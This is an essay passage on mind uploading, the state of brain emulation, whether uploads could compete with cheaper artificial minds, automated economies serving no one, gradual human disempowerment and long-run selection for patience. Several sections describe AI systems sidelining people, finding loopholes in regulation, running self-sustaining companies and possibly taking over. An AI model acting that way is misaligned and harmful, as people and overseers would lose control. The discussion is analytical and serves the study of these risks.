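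Some changes in values matter more than others. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes Katja Grace telling Hanson that she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but would mind no longer caring whether she had food she enjoyed. She gives AIs that just want to make a profit as an example of a worrying change. Hanson replies that people already want to make a profit. But most people also want to spend it on something, and an edit that left only the desire for profit would remove their reason for wanting it.

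Future people's approval is weak evidence if the process that changed them would have made them approve anyway. An employer who edits a worker to love drafting contracts can easily make her love having been edited too. Her approval would be worth more if she had tried both ways of living and could still go back. Hanson has since raised a similar doubt himself. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes in values are typically the outcome of a fight whose winners then explain why everyone should be happy with the result, and he asks how far anyone can trust them. Descendants who simply valued having more descendants would presumably approve of themselves, yet in Overcoming Bias' *On Evolved Values*, Hanson calls the prediction that enough further evolution will produce them one of the most disturbing he knows.

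But present values are also those of the winners of earlier fights, so present people aren't neutral judges either. *Truth and Human Nature* (2005), an earlier post on McCluskey's blog, agrees with Hanson that disputes between generations come partly from "moral arrogance", which means overestimating how well one knows what is best for others. An upload who has never wanted free time might fairly question other people's belief that she needs it.

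Her question is a good one for judging whether her life goes well, but it is less relevant to whether uploading has preserved what people value now, because that has to be judged by present values. If a monastery becomes a hotel, the guests may be happier than the monks were, but the monastery hasn't survived. Someone could think a world of contented, tireless workers was good and still say that most of what her own generation cared about had been lost.

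Hanson's advice also works only if the residents of a world have a point of view. It suits the all-work world, whose residents might persuade a visitor that they live well. But the Mindless Outsourcers have no point of view, so if one of their modules produced a speech praising their way of life, it would not express what anyone believed.

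## Could uploaded people hold their place against artificial minds?

Hanson's lawyer could refuse ever to be copied or edited and still lose her livelihood if an artificial mind did her job for less. Hanson expected uploads to arrive before artificial minds, but as of late 2026 nobody is close to running a particular person's brain on a computer. Artificial minds already often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

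### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on mapping brains, recording their activity and simulating them. Mapping is furthest along. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for a worm with about 300 neurons and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain scanned finely enough to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Images of an entire human brain at this level of detail would fill at least two billion terabytes.

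Recording neural activity is harder because the brain has to be alive. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons, usually with too few images per second to catch individual signals. In mice, the record is about a million neurons out of 70 million. Light scatters in deep tissue, so Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

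Computers are already large enough to run a crude simulation of a human brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes an experiment at Fudan University in which 14,000 graphics processors simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from a scan much too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections.

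Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he says the date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the wait as much as people hope, because much of the work is cutting, staining and imaging tissue, and chemistry limits its speed. He also expects the first human emulation to be generic because its makers will have to combine data from many brains, which means that nobody would survive in it.

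Even a perfect map of a woman's brain would show it only at the moment of the scan. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) identifies learning as the most uncertain part of brain emulation. Most existing models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a new memory. To fix this, engineers would need to know how connections change over days and weeks, which depends on sleep, hormones, genes and much else. If they got the rules slightly wrong, the upload might be recognisable but have a different temperament, like someone who has been on a powerful drug for years, and her family would probably notice the change before her employer did.

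### The fly that wasn't quite uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, with a flickering picture of its brain alongside.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the system. When the fly meets virtual dust or sugar, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in a simplified model of a real fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Activity spreads through the model for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and sends instructions such as "turn" or "groom" to separate programs that move the limbs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

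Those separate programs produce most of the behaviour a viewer notices. They had already been trained to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only has to signal whether to go forward or turn. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's model has none of them. Eon Systems itself describes the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative", acknowledges that engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and lists learning, hunger and hormones among the things that are largely missing.

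Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington showed that a walking virtual fly proves little. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body, and trained a network between the two until the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a randomly wired network might have worked just as well in Eon's fly. The published reviews of Brunton's paper, *The digital sphinx*, support her criticism of Eon, but one reviewer complains that her team hadn't tried a random network either. Another suggests that the worm's circuits may have helped, since worms also move rhythmically. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's fly was not a full copy. Even Hanson, who advises the company, reposted a sceptical comment about its claim,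 according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

Still, Shiu and others had shown in 2024 that the same fly brain model, built mainly from a wiring diagram, could predict which neurons respond to certain stimuli and which circuits control feeding and grooming. So the structure of a dead brain reveals a good deal about how it worked when it was alive, which should encourage anyone hoping to be scanned. But Carboncopies argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to test an emulation, and that researchers must also compare its internal activity with a real brain's. A customer buying an upload of her father would face the same difficulty, because other software could be generating his jokes while the scanned brain did almost nothing.

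### Which will come first?

*Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. They thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of consciousness in principle, with a median estimate of 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine-learning systems. But they thought the first conscious system actually created was more likely to be a machine-learning system, with a median probability of 50 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a brain simulation. The median probability that no conscious computer system would ever be created was 20 per cent.

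The experts who expected emulation to be late cited the difficulty of scanning, the shortage of computing power and the record of earlier projects. Parts of Europe's Human Brain Project, for example, had fallen well short of their goals. Investors were also putting far more money into machine learning than into emulation. Some experts thought AI might eventually speed emulation up, but uploads would then enter an economy that already had capable AI.

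The 15 per cent figure probably overstates the chance that uploads will reach the labour market first. The question was about consciousness, not the ability to do a job, and an emulated animal would have counted. A brain simulation could be the first conscious computer even if artificial minds were already doing most of the work, provided those minds were not conscious.

### Ten dollars against a hundred

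Suppose an upload costs 100 dollars a year to run, and an artificial mind can do the same work for 10. No employer will pay the upload more than 10 dollars. She is 90 dollars short every year, and unless somebody gives her the money, it has to come from things she owns. If her investments return 5 per cent, she needs

(100 − 10) ÷ 0.05 = 1,800 dollars.

If she didn't work, she would need 2,000 dollars in savings. Her whole career therefore does no more for her than another 200 dollars of savings. Running more slowly would make her savings last longer, as it would for a retired upload, but her earnings still wouldn't cover her costs, because at a tenth of the speed she costs 10 dollars a year and earns only one.

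Hanson's employers kept making copies because each one earned more than it cost. Here every copy would lose 90 dollars a year, so nobody would make one for profit, and artificial minds would multiply instead. An upload who has capital could benefit from this, because an employer who doesn't want her labour has no reason to edit her mind, and she can keep her sister, her music and her idle afternoons. But an upload without capital is in a worse position than Hanson's workers. Sleeping less or concentrating better wouldn't be enough for her to break even. She would have to do the same work with a tenth of the hardware and energy, and cutting that much might leave very little of her.

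A further fall in the price of artificial minds would hardly affect her. If it fell from 10 dollars to one, she would need 1,980 dollars of capital instead of 1,800. A rise in the price of computing would be much more dangerous. If the owners of artificial minds bid up the price of hardware and energy tenfold, she would cost 1,000 dollars a year to run and earn 100, so she would need 18,000 dollars of capital. Owning her machine would protect her from higher rent, but she would still have to pay for electricity.

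The real figures would be far worse at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 of the powerful chips used for AI, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. Renting them would cost about 40,000 dollars an hour, or 350 million dollars a year. An upload living on investments at 5 per cent would need 7 billion dollars. Even if she ran at five times human speed, roughly the most the essay considers feasible with current equipment, an hour of her work would cost 8,000 dollars, compared with about 200 for a senior professional with a body. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. (The estimates are rough, and an AI model helped to produce them.)

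The cost of running an upload would fall, perhaps a long way. The essay cites Carlsmith's estimate that a computer could match the brain's cognitive work with about a thousandth of the computation. If an upload's price fell by the same factor, she would cost 40 dollars an hour and could undercut the professional. She probably still couldn't undercut an artificial mind, because a faithful copy of a brain has to include a lot of activity that is irrelevant to an employer's work. Her best chance would be in jobs where the customer wants a human, or one human in particular. A widower who misses his wife won't accept a cheaper substitute. But he can pay for her company only if he has money, and in this economy he too would need to own assets to have any.

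### Wyeth's competing emulations

Uploads would have better prospects if somebody could make them without a scanner before artificial minds got too far ahead. In 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth proposed treating alignment, the problem of building an AI that pursues its user's aims, as a form of uploading. He argued that a faithful copy of a person would share most of that person's aims even if it ran faster, and he had seen no other convincing way to build a capable mind that would share them. He planned to train a program from scratch to predict one person's actions. At first the program would also receive recordings of her brain activity, which would make prediction easy. The trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the program had to do more of the brain's processing itself.

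Wyeth said he would want to live in a world of competing human emulations, which sounded more interesting to him than having one company build a benevolent machine to rule everybody. He has a point, because uploads who disagree, trade and compete would continue a recognisably human way of life, and none of them would have to be right about what everyone else should value.

It is less clear whether his method would produce people. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. Wyeth hopes that enough brain data would lead the program to emulate the person. If the program only learned to imitate the person, Chalmers's argument for conscious uploads wouldn't apply, and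 the competing emulations might have no experiences. Wyeth also accepts that predicting a person can be harder than being one. Training could therefore produce something cleverer than the person, with its own aims, though he thinks good enough data could prevent this.

Another participant asked what would happen if one firm used only uploaded humans and a rival was willing to abandon the human design. The rival's minds might hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for people, and split into several personalities that later merged again. The question implied that the rival would win. Wyeth replied that this sounded like gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as machines replace them, and suggested several ways the upload firm might still win.

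Regulation could put a rival firm out of business for modifying minds recklessly, but only if it were enforced everywhere with a large enough data centre. A single rival that escaped could outgrow all the firms that obeyed.

Uploads might also learn to improve themselves with almost no competitive disadvantage. If they had none at all, they would need no protection, and a modest lead at the start would let them keep most resources. But Wyeth himself guessed in his proposal that human brains are rather inefficient, and that the handicap would be worse than a fixed multiple. Even a small handicap would eventually erase a large lead. If upload firms began with 90 per cent of all capital and grew by 5 per cent a year while their rivals grew by 6, the two groups would be equal after about 230 years. The improvements could also change the uploads themselves. Someone who gave herself a million-item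 memory and several personalities might keep up with artificial minds by becoming much like them.

The favourable start is in doubt because artificial minds already have the lead. To reverse that, governments would have to hold AI back until uploads caught up. Wyeth would welcome a pause but doubts that a very long one is achievable, because the controls would have to become stricter as computing got cheaper. This answer therefore needs a great deal of enforcement before the competition begins, although at first it seems to need none.

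Wyeth also suggested that emulations might coordinate once they were intelligent enough and companies had less power, or that a small team of early emulations might take some decisive action to end the danger. Intelligence could help people reach an agreement, but the firm that broke it would gain the most, so the others would need a way to stop that firm. The decisive action would also be enforcement, by a few people whom nobody else had chosen. Uploads could hold their place without anyone restraining their rivals only if they could improve without giving anything up, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

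### Are uploads any safer than people?

Answers that rely on enforcement often give uploads considerable power. Roger Dearnaley argues, however, that uploads are no safer than people, because a faithful copy of a person keeps that person's selfishness as well as their affections. Human desires did not stop Stalin from harming the people he ruled, and people need locks because they cannot always count on one another's goodwill.

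Dearnaley argues that human decency developed among rough equals, who could resist or punish anyone who took advantage of them, and that law still works largely because no criminal is vastly more capable than everyone else. An upload who could run faster, copy himself and raise his own intelligence would no longer be roughly equal to everyone else. Dearnaley imagines someone who uploads early and makes himself brilliant, but ends up at the mercy of a tyrant who has enhanced himself much further. Most uploads would be among the victims. He concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and that it will be safe only when a trustworthy AI, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, can enforce the law.

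Wyeth answered a similar worry by proposing to upload a fairly large number of people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that if some turned out to be cruel, the rest could join forces and restrain them, as people do now. That seems reasonable if the uploads remain roughly equal, but Dearnaley expects that they won't. Another critic argued that the owner of a private server could do anything to the uploads on it without being detected. Governments respect their citizens' rights partly because citizens can rise up, the critic said, and people locked inside someone else's computer can't. Wyeth replied that people would put an enormous amount of thought into such problems before uploading became practical. That may be true, but the server owners would also be making plans to suit their own interests.

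Dearnaley's warning applies mainly to uploads who gain power. Ordinary uploads would pose little threat in an economy where an artificial mind does their work for a tenth of the cost. If some of them became powerful enough to compete, they could also endanger those who had stayed as they were. An upload who wants to go on being herself would therefore need protection from both artificial minds and more powerful uploads, even if she had 1,800 dollars.

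## Could an economy keep growing while serving no one?

An upload who lives on her investments doesn't need an employer, but she does need the firms she has invested in to keep paying her and someone to keep selling her computing. A reason to expect this is that firms make things for customers and earn money for shareholders, and both have so far ultimately been people. Scott Alexander asked in 2016 whether they would always have to be.

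### The battery company

Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor of the batteries believes that technology can improve the human race. The workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a very large yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother eventually buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company pursues profit, but everyone involved wants the profit for something else.

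The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each replacement raises profits and removes a person who wanted something besides profit. Next, an automated venture capital fund replaces the shareholders. Finally, the company stops serving the mother and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between automated sites. Once this has happened everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies that supply other automated companies. These companies could still open mines, build railways and eventually fly to other planets for more raw materials. The economy would grow strongly, but Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* calls the result "utterly pointless".

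A company can't dismiss its customers the way it can dismiss its chief executive. Customers drop out only if they run out of money or other buyers outbid them. So the story needs a reason why people would become poor compared with machines.

Alexander says that the British philosopher Nick Land inspired the idea, though he warns that he may have misread Land. Land describes capitalism as a process that increasingly runs itself and will leave people behind. He sides with that process because he values the growth of intelligence above anything that humans happen to care about. Alexander takes the prospect seriously but sides with the mother and her child. Land's view is easier to accept if the intelligence that replaces people has experiences of its own, because otherwise the growth he welcomes benefits nobody.

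### Who would buy the batteries?

When companies lay off workers, businesses lose customers, so it might seem that automation on this scale would have to stop. One reader of Alexander's essay argued that seven billion consumers can't be replaced, even though investors and managers can. Even if nearly all of those consumers became obsolete, he wrote, a few million exceptionally rich people who had owned the first AIs would still buy things.

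Firms may not stop, however, because each one loses only a small part of the spending that its own redundancies destroy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a market in which N firms share the same customers. Each firm automates a share of its jobs equal to

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

where s is what it saves by automating a job, ℓ is the spending lost when a worker loses that job, and k measures how quickly further automation becomes more expensive. A single firm would take the whole of ℓ into account. With ten firms, each counts only a tenth of it, so together they automate more than is good for their own sales.

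The owners could offset some of the lost sales by spending their profits. If they spend a fraction c of their profits in the same market, N in the formula becomes N(1 − c) + c. With ten firms and owners who spend half their profits, each firm behaves as if there were 5.5 firms and counts 18 per cent of the lost spending instead of 10 per cent. The gap would close only if the owners spent all their profits in that market, and the paper finds that it stays open under realistic assumptions.

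So the need for buyers won't necessarily restrain anyone. But if nobody replaced the lost customers, the economy would slump. It could keep growing without people only if the machines bought from one another.

Alexander imagines two companies that keep growing while serving no one. One makes steel and buys only mining robots, while the other makes mining robots and buys only steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs enough ore for 11 tonnes before it wears out. If a robot sells for 10.5 tonnes, each company gains half a tonne per sale. If both put their gains into more robots, the number of robots rises by 10 per cent each generation and is 117 times higher after fifty generations. Nobody outside the two companies has to want steel. The growth isn't a bubble, because neither company is counting on a more foolish buyer later. It fails only if a robot yields less steel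 than it takes to build. If each robot yielded only 9 tonnes, the two companies would shrink and eventually stop.

A real loop would also need energy, land, repairs and thousands of other inputs. Alexander admits he can't tell whether a whole economy could form such a loop, but notes that it would only have to happen once. He also mentions two pricing programs that, without anyone planning it, reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than 20 million dollars. That loop changed a price but produced no goods.

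### Shareholders of last resort

Alexander also gives the best argument against his own story. In a world with people and no companies, the first company has to sell to people. Later companies can sell to that company, and others to them, but the chain always leads back to a person who wants something. Similarly, one fund may belong to another, but somebody put up the original money. He therefore thinks humans should always be the "stockholders of last resort", although he adds "(is this right?)".

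If he is right, the steel and robot companies belong to someone who could stop the reinvestment at any time and build a concert hall instead. An automated economy would then still serve a purpose, as a dishwasher does. But the argument shows only that companies start out serving people, and there are several ways they might stop.

An economy could come to serve no one if small errors accumulate. Alexander suggests that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any customer, and each layer serves the one below it slightly wrong, the mine may end up doing something nobody wants. If each layer kept 99 per cent of the original purpose, only 37 per cent would be left after a hundred. He cites a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in when prices reach them. He isn't sure whose needs that would serve.

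Somebody might also create a company without owners on purpose. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, in an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, expects people to keep launching self-sustaining machine societies, for instance by giving an AI a bitcoin wallet and telling it to make money, partly because they want to be on the right side of history. This is a possible answer to Alexander, who couldn't see why a rich person would pay for a closed loop. Alexander also describes a ride-hailing app that pays anyone who lends it processing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it couldn't close the app without arresting every driver and passenger. If such an app kept its earnings, no shareholder would ultimately receive them.

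The law might even recognize companies like this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for companies run by AI agents, so that courts can work out which agent is liable for what. It accepts that successful companies would accumulate resources and that AIs might come to control much of the economy. It raises the question of what the alternative would be, suggests directing some of the gains to people who lose their jobs, and leaves the remaining dangers to politics. But politics may not be able to handle those dangers if the companies can pay for lobbyists.

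A company can also ruin its owners while following its instructions, because a program told to maximise shareholder value has not been told to keep the shareholders alive. Alexander thinks it might even destroy humanity if other automated investors were ready to take over the shares. He expects regulation to fail because a very intelligent system would find loopholes in the government's rules.

He didn't believe the future would look like this. He thought it wasn't "weird enough", and he expected a superintelligent AI to transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it. But he thought something like the ascended economy would follow if Hanson's other assumptions held and uploads turned out not to be important as workers. The second condition is now quite plausible, because artificial minds may do an upload's work for much less than the upload costs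 to run.

### Uploads as owners

Uploads could lose all their jobs and still decide what the economy is for. Suppose ten billion of them own every company, and each receives 1,000 dollars a year in dividends and needs 100 to run. They could spend the other 900 on music, gardens, research or time with their friends, and the machines would produce whatever they ordered. No one would have to give up her patience or her love for her sister to stay employed. Losing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive would do little harm, because the owners and the customers would still be people.

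Uploads would also be able to use more of an economy's output than people with bodies. Alexander worries that an economy spreading across the galaxy would have absurdly little to do for a few billion humans, and imagines the super-rich ordering glacier water from Pluto. But an upload can turn almost any amount of computing into more life by running faster or for longer. So the economy could grow for a very long time before its owners ran out of sensible uses for its output.

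All this depends on the uploads keeping what they own. Companies need investors for the same reason they need workers, and they might stop needing investors too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which automation can pay for its own expansion. Suppose expansion costs $20 billion a year and automated firms can supply $12 billion from their profits. The other $8 billion has to come from workers' savings, and the workers who provide it acquire a share of the firms. Once profits reach $20 billion, the firms no longer need those savings. The paper treats this as separate from whether machines can do every job, so workers might no longer be needed as savers while many still had work.

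An upload who bought shares before breakaway still owns them afterward. But someone who arrives later with no capital has little to buy shares with, since wages, as Restrepo's model suggests, will be a vanishing part of total income. Even the early buyer depends on the state continuing to protect her, because a share is only a claim that a court will enforce.

### When a state doesn't need its citizens

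In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and four co-authors argued that this protection is weaker than it looks. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them in each, without any sudden takeover. This could happen even if every AI did what its operator asked. The paper's central claim is that these systems have served people tolerably well because none of them could work without people.

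Firms replace workers, and then managers, with machines because competitors that do so have lower costs. The state then collects less from wages and more from the profits of machines. A general strike could bankrupt a government that raises 70 of every 100 dollars from people's work, so that government has to negotiate, but one that raises 99 from machines can ignore the strikers indefinitely. The state also no longer relies on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

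The mechanism is harder to identify in culture. Customs that ruined the people who followed them used to die out with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect whose ideals ruled out violence and sex. If AIs write most of the books, keep people company and talk mainly to one another, a set of ideas could spread widely without benefiting humans.

Losses in one area make losses in others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich through automation can spend money persuading voters and officials to allow more of it. A country or firm that refuses further automation may fall behind its rivals.

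In the interview, Duvenaud describes the protection that people have had until now: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. The elites disliked the change but had to accept it. The competition that once forced rulers to share power could also force them to take it back. Duvenaud thinks that unemployed citizens living on a state income would have a strong reason to become full-time activists, since a bigger payment for one group might mean a smaller one for another. Governments might restrict protest just to remain stable.

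Oil states give some idea of how this could go. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where the ruling family's relatives have comfortable posts and little political freedom, with Norway, where a democratic government shares the money. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive for decades after a state stops depending on its citizens' labour, although Norway still needs people to do almost everything else.

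### The aristocrats and the acre

Duvenaud thinks people might collect a small rent forever, and he doesn't claim to have proved that owners would lose their property. But he compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet missed most of the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He saw something similar in 2025, when ordinary savers couldn't directly buy shares in private AI companies such as Anthropic.

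He expects the early decades to be pleasant, with very cheap goods and services and people without jobs living in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. He expects trouble once repeated doubling of that economy makes land or energy scarce again. Ten or a hundred people may then be living on an acre that could support millions of simulated minds, and others may see this as a criminal waste.

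Duvenaud thinks property taxes could eventually force people off their land and into being uploaded, without anyone having to steal the land. He notes that people already praise these taxes for encouraging older couples to leave houses that are too big for them. On his account, some people may be uploaded because they can no longer afford a body. He estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, which includes outcomes where people survive only as a "crappy lossy copy that never gets run".

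Duvenaud also discusses a gentler digital future in which people earn money from AI assistants trained on their data. Workshop Labs, a company he advises, plans to train such an assistant for each customer and let her collect its wages. This might help her build up some capital, but the assistant would not be an upload, and it could not keep her alive once its earnings stopped. Duvenaud agrees that the value of her data would fall towards zero in the long run, and he worries that such companies might speed up the process they hope to soften.

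### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* runs only one way, with each loss of influence leading to another and hardly anyone fighting back. He thinks this treats technology as if it developed by itself. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that inventors may open a door, but people still decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can empty the bank, the expectation of being replaced could lead to mass movements, bans or violent conflict long before machines can replace everyone.

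This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less clear that it makes a good outcome likely. Strikes, boycotts and blockades work because somebody needs the people taking part, so they would be most effective early on. Duvenaud recalls the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital and honked for weeks during the pandemic. In an automated economy, nobody would have a truck of their own to bring. He doesn't expect a smooth decline either. He thinks people will most likely lose some of their influence gradually, then lose the rest quickly in a coup or an AI takeover.

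In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson criticizes the paper on different grounds. He guesses that the slow processes it describes are about ten times less likely to cause disaster than an extreme concentration of power or an AI with the wrong aims. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a trustworthy AI might give them more effective control over their situation than they have now. He adds that people might be able to deal with slow problems as they appear.

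Duvenaud agrees that good advice from AIs is the main reason for hope, but he gives two reasons why it might not be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, because no one can stop preparing unless others do too. Governments might also keep the most obedient AIs for themselves and give citizens versions that won't help organise a protest. In a written reply to critics, Duvenaud imagines a government whose AI has muddled instructions because rival factions keep editing them. The AI follows them but ends up promoting the growth of one part of the state while everyone else is permanently sidelined. He suggests that civilisation's failure to serve its members may be "a second alignment problem".

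The disagreement is partly about who would still have money. Davidson also argues that as long as people are the big spenders, artists and companies will have to please them, even if the artists are machines. Duvenaud accepts this, but he expects the human market to become a small niche in a much larger economy. That niche could last as long as nobody richer wanted its space.

### If the owners are uploads

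Digital survival would remove very little of this danger. The danger depends on whether companies and governments need people, and an upload whose work a machine can do more cheaply is as dispensable as a person with a body. Using no farmland would not protect the upload either. If an artificial mind costs a tenth as much to run, anyone who resents ten people for occupying an acre can also resent one upload for using resources that could run ten artificial minds.

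In some ways her position would be worse. A government that wants to stop people with bodies from protesting has to find and arrest them, but it could stop uploads by ordering the data centre to pause them until after the election. Uploads would also have no crops to fall back on, and they couldn't hide from whoever ran the hardware.

Uploads might also have trouble proving that they count as people. Duvenaud expects fights over who counts as human if that status brings a share of the wealth, with mixtures of human and machine demanding to be included. If the definition were loose enough to admit any program that claimed to remember a childhood, each new program would shrink an upload's share, but a stricter definition might exclude a woman whose brain was scanned last week.

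The comparison with the aristocracy also looks less comforting for uploads. An aristocrat whose share of the national wealth fell could still eat well, because industrialists did not buy up all the bread. An upload needs computing to live, and the richer machines would be buying computing too. Suppose her shares pay 500 dollars a year and running her costs 100. If her income grows by 3 per cent a year and the price of computing grows by 5 per cent, after 84 years she can no longer pay for the computing she needs, even though she still has all her shares and her income is twelve times what it was. To avoid that, she would have to spend less early on and reinvest more.

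## Does long-run selection work against those who care about value?

An upload who reinvests more of her income can afford to run for longer, whatever she wants the time for. In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used similar reasoning to argue, more optimistically than many people he had heard, that empathy can survive cut-throat competition. He argued that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. To keep the second person from expanding unchecked, the first will expand too, or join others in stopping him, and spend her share on making people happy later.

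Christiano thinks selection favours patience rather than selfishness. He expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then. In his scenarios, Bostrom assumes that a love of music or friends holds back anyone who has it. If Christiano is right, it holds back only people who insist on indulging it early.

### Why animals and charities are poor guides

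Evolution has produced few patient altruists, despite having had a very long time to do so. Christiano attributes this to the fact that animals don't choose what to do by working backwards from a distant goal. A squirrel buries nuts without any plan for its grandchildren. Animals multiplied only if they had short-sighted drives, such as hunger and lust, that happened to lead to offspring. Organisations have a similar weakness. A company that pursues growth for its own sake expands easily, but a charity that ought to grow now to do more good later struggles to do so without compromising its aims. A mind that planned well enough could treat growth purely as a means, and selection would then not favour one final goal over another.

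People also lose influence whenever they try to pass it on. Children don't inherit their parents' values, and parents have limited power to instil them. A foundation can grow only by hiring, and new staff gradually shift it back towards the beliefs of the available recruits. An upload could staff the foundation with copies of herself, who would all start with her exact aims.

### What patience earns

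Suppose an investor spends a fraction 1 − b of her wealth each year and earns a return r on the rest. Her wealth W then changes from one year to the next like this:

Wₜ₊₁ = b(1 + r)Wₜ

Here b is her discount factor, a number below one that says how much she values next year against this year. (If every doubling of her spending gives her the same extra satisfaction, her best plan is to keep exactly the fraction b each year and spend the rest.)

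Suppose two investors earn the same return, but one is patient, with b = 0.99, and the other is impatient, with b = 0.98. The return cancels out of the ratio of their wealth, which shifts in the patient investor's favour by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1 per cent, every year. If she starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, the ratio must grow 99-fold before she draws level, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(0.99/0.98), or about 450 years. After a thousand years she has 99.6 per cent of the combined wealth.

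*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) shows that in a model economy where households differ in patience and can't borrow against future wages, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital, and the rest live on their wages. Uploads couldn't live on their wages if artificial minds did the same work for a tenth of the price.

Patient investors have not taken over yet, and one reason may be biological. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, calculates that if evolution has shaped human patience, long-term interest rates should be about 2 per cent a year, which corresponds to the impatient investor's discount factor of 0.98. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post by Hanson, gives the intuition that a gain one generation away counts for about half as much because a child carries half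 of a parent's genes. One of his readers thought ageing explained more, since there is little point in saving for a time when one will be frail or dead. Both reasons would be weaker for uploads, because a copy shares everything with the original and nobody needs to die of old age.

Hanson is more puzzled that nations, religions and firms neglect the future, since they outlive their members. Returns on investment have long been higher than economic growth, so a patient institution could have turned a small investment into a large share of future wealth. He suspects that cultures haven't yet learned how to trust organised groups with long-term plans and large assets. The record of large projects gives them little reason to. Projects costing more than a billion dollars account for about 8 per cent of world output, and they usually run late, go over budget and return less than they cost. But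 Hanson agrees with Christiano that competition will eventually lead to dominant actors who take a long view. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he calls the day this starts "Long View Day" and ranks it with the arrival of cheap emulations and the discovery of alien life. In a passage repeated in *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he is delighted that someone will finally stop neglecting the future.

We can add Christiano's point about copying to the wealth model. Suppose a patient family dedicates its fortune to a cause, but half the heirs abandon the cause every thirty years and live like everyone else. The cause then loses about 2.3 per cent of its backing each year. Its wealth grows by a yearly factor of 0.99 × 0.977 × (1 + r), or about 0.967(1 + r), which is lower than the impatient investor's, even though the family saves more than its neighbours. If the heirs were exact copies who never changed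 their minds, the 2.3 per cent loss would disappear and the cause's wealth would again grow faster than the impatient investor's.

### Patient fanatics

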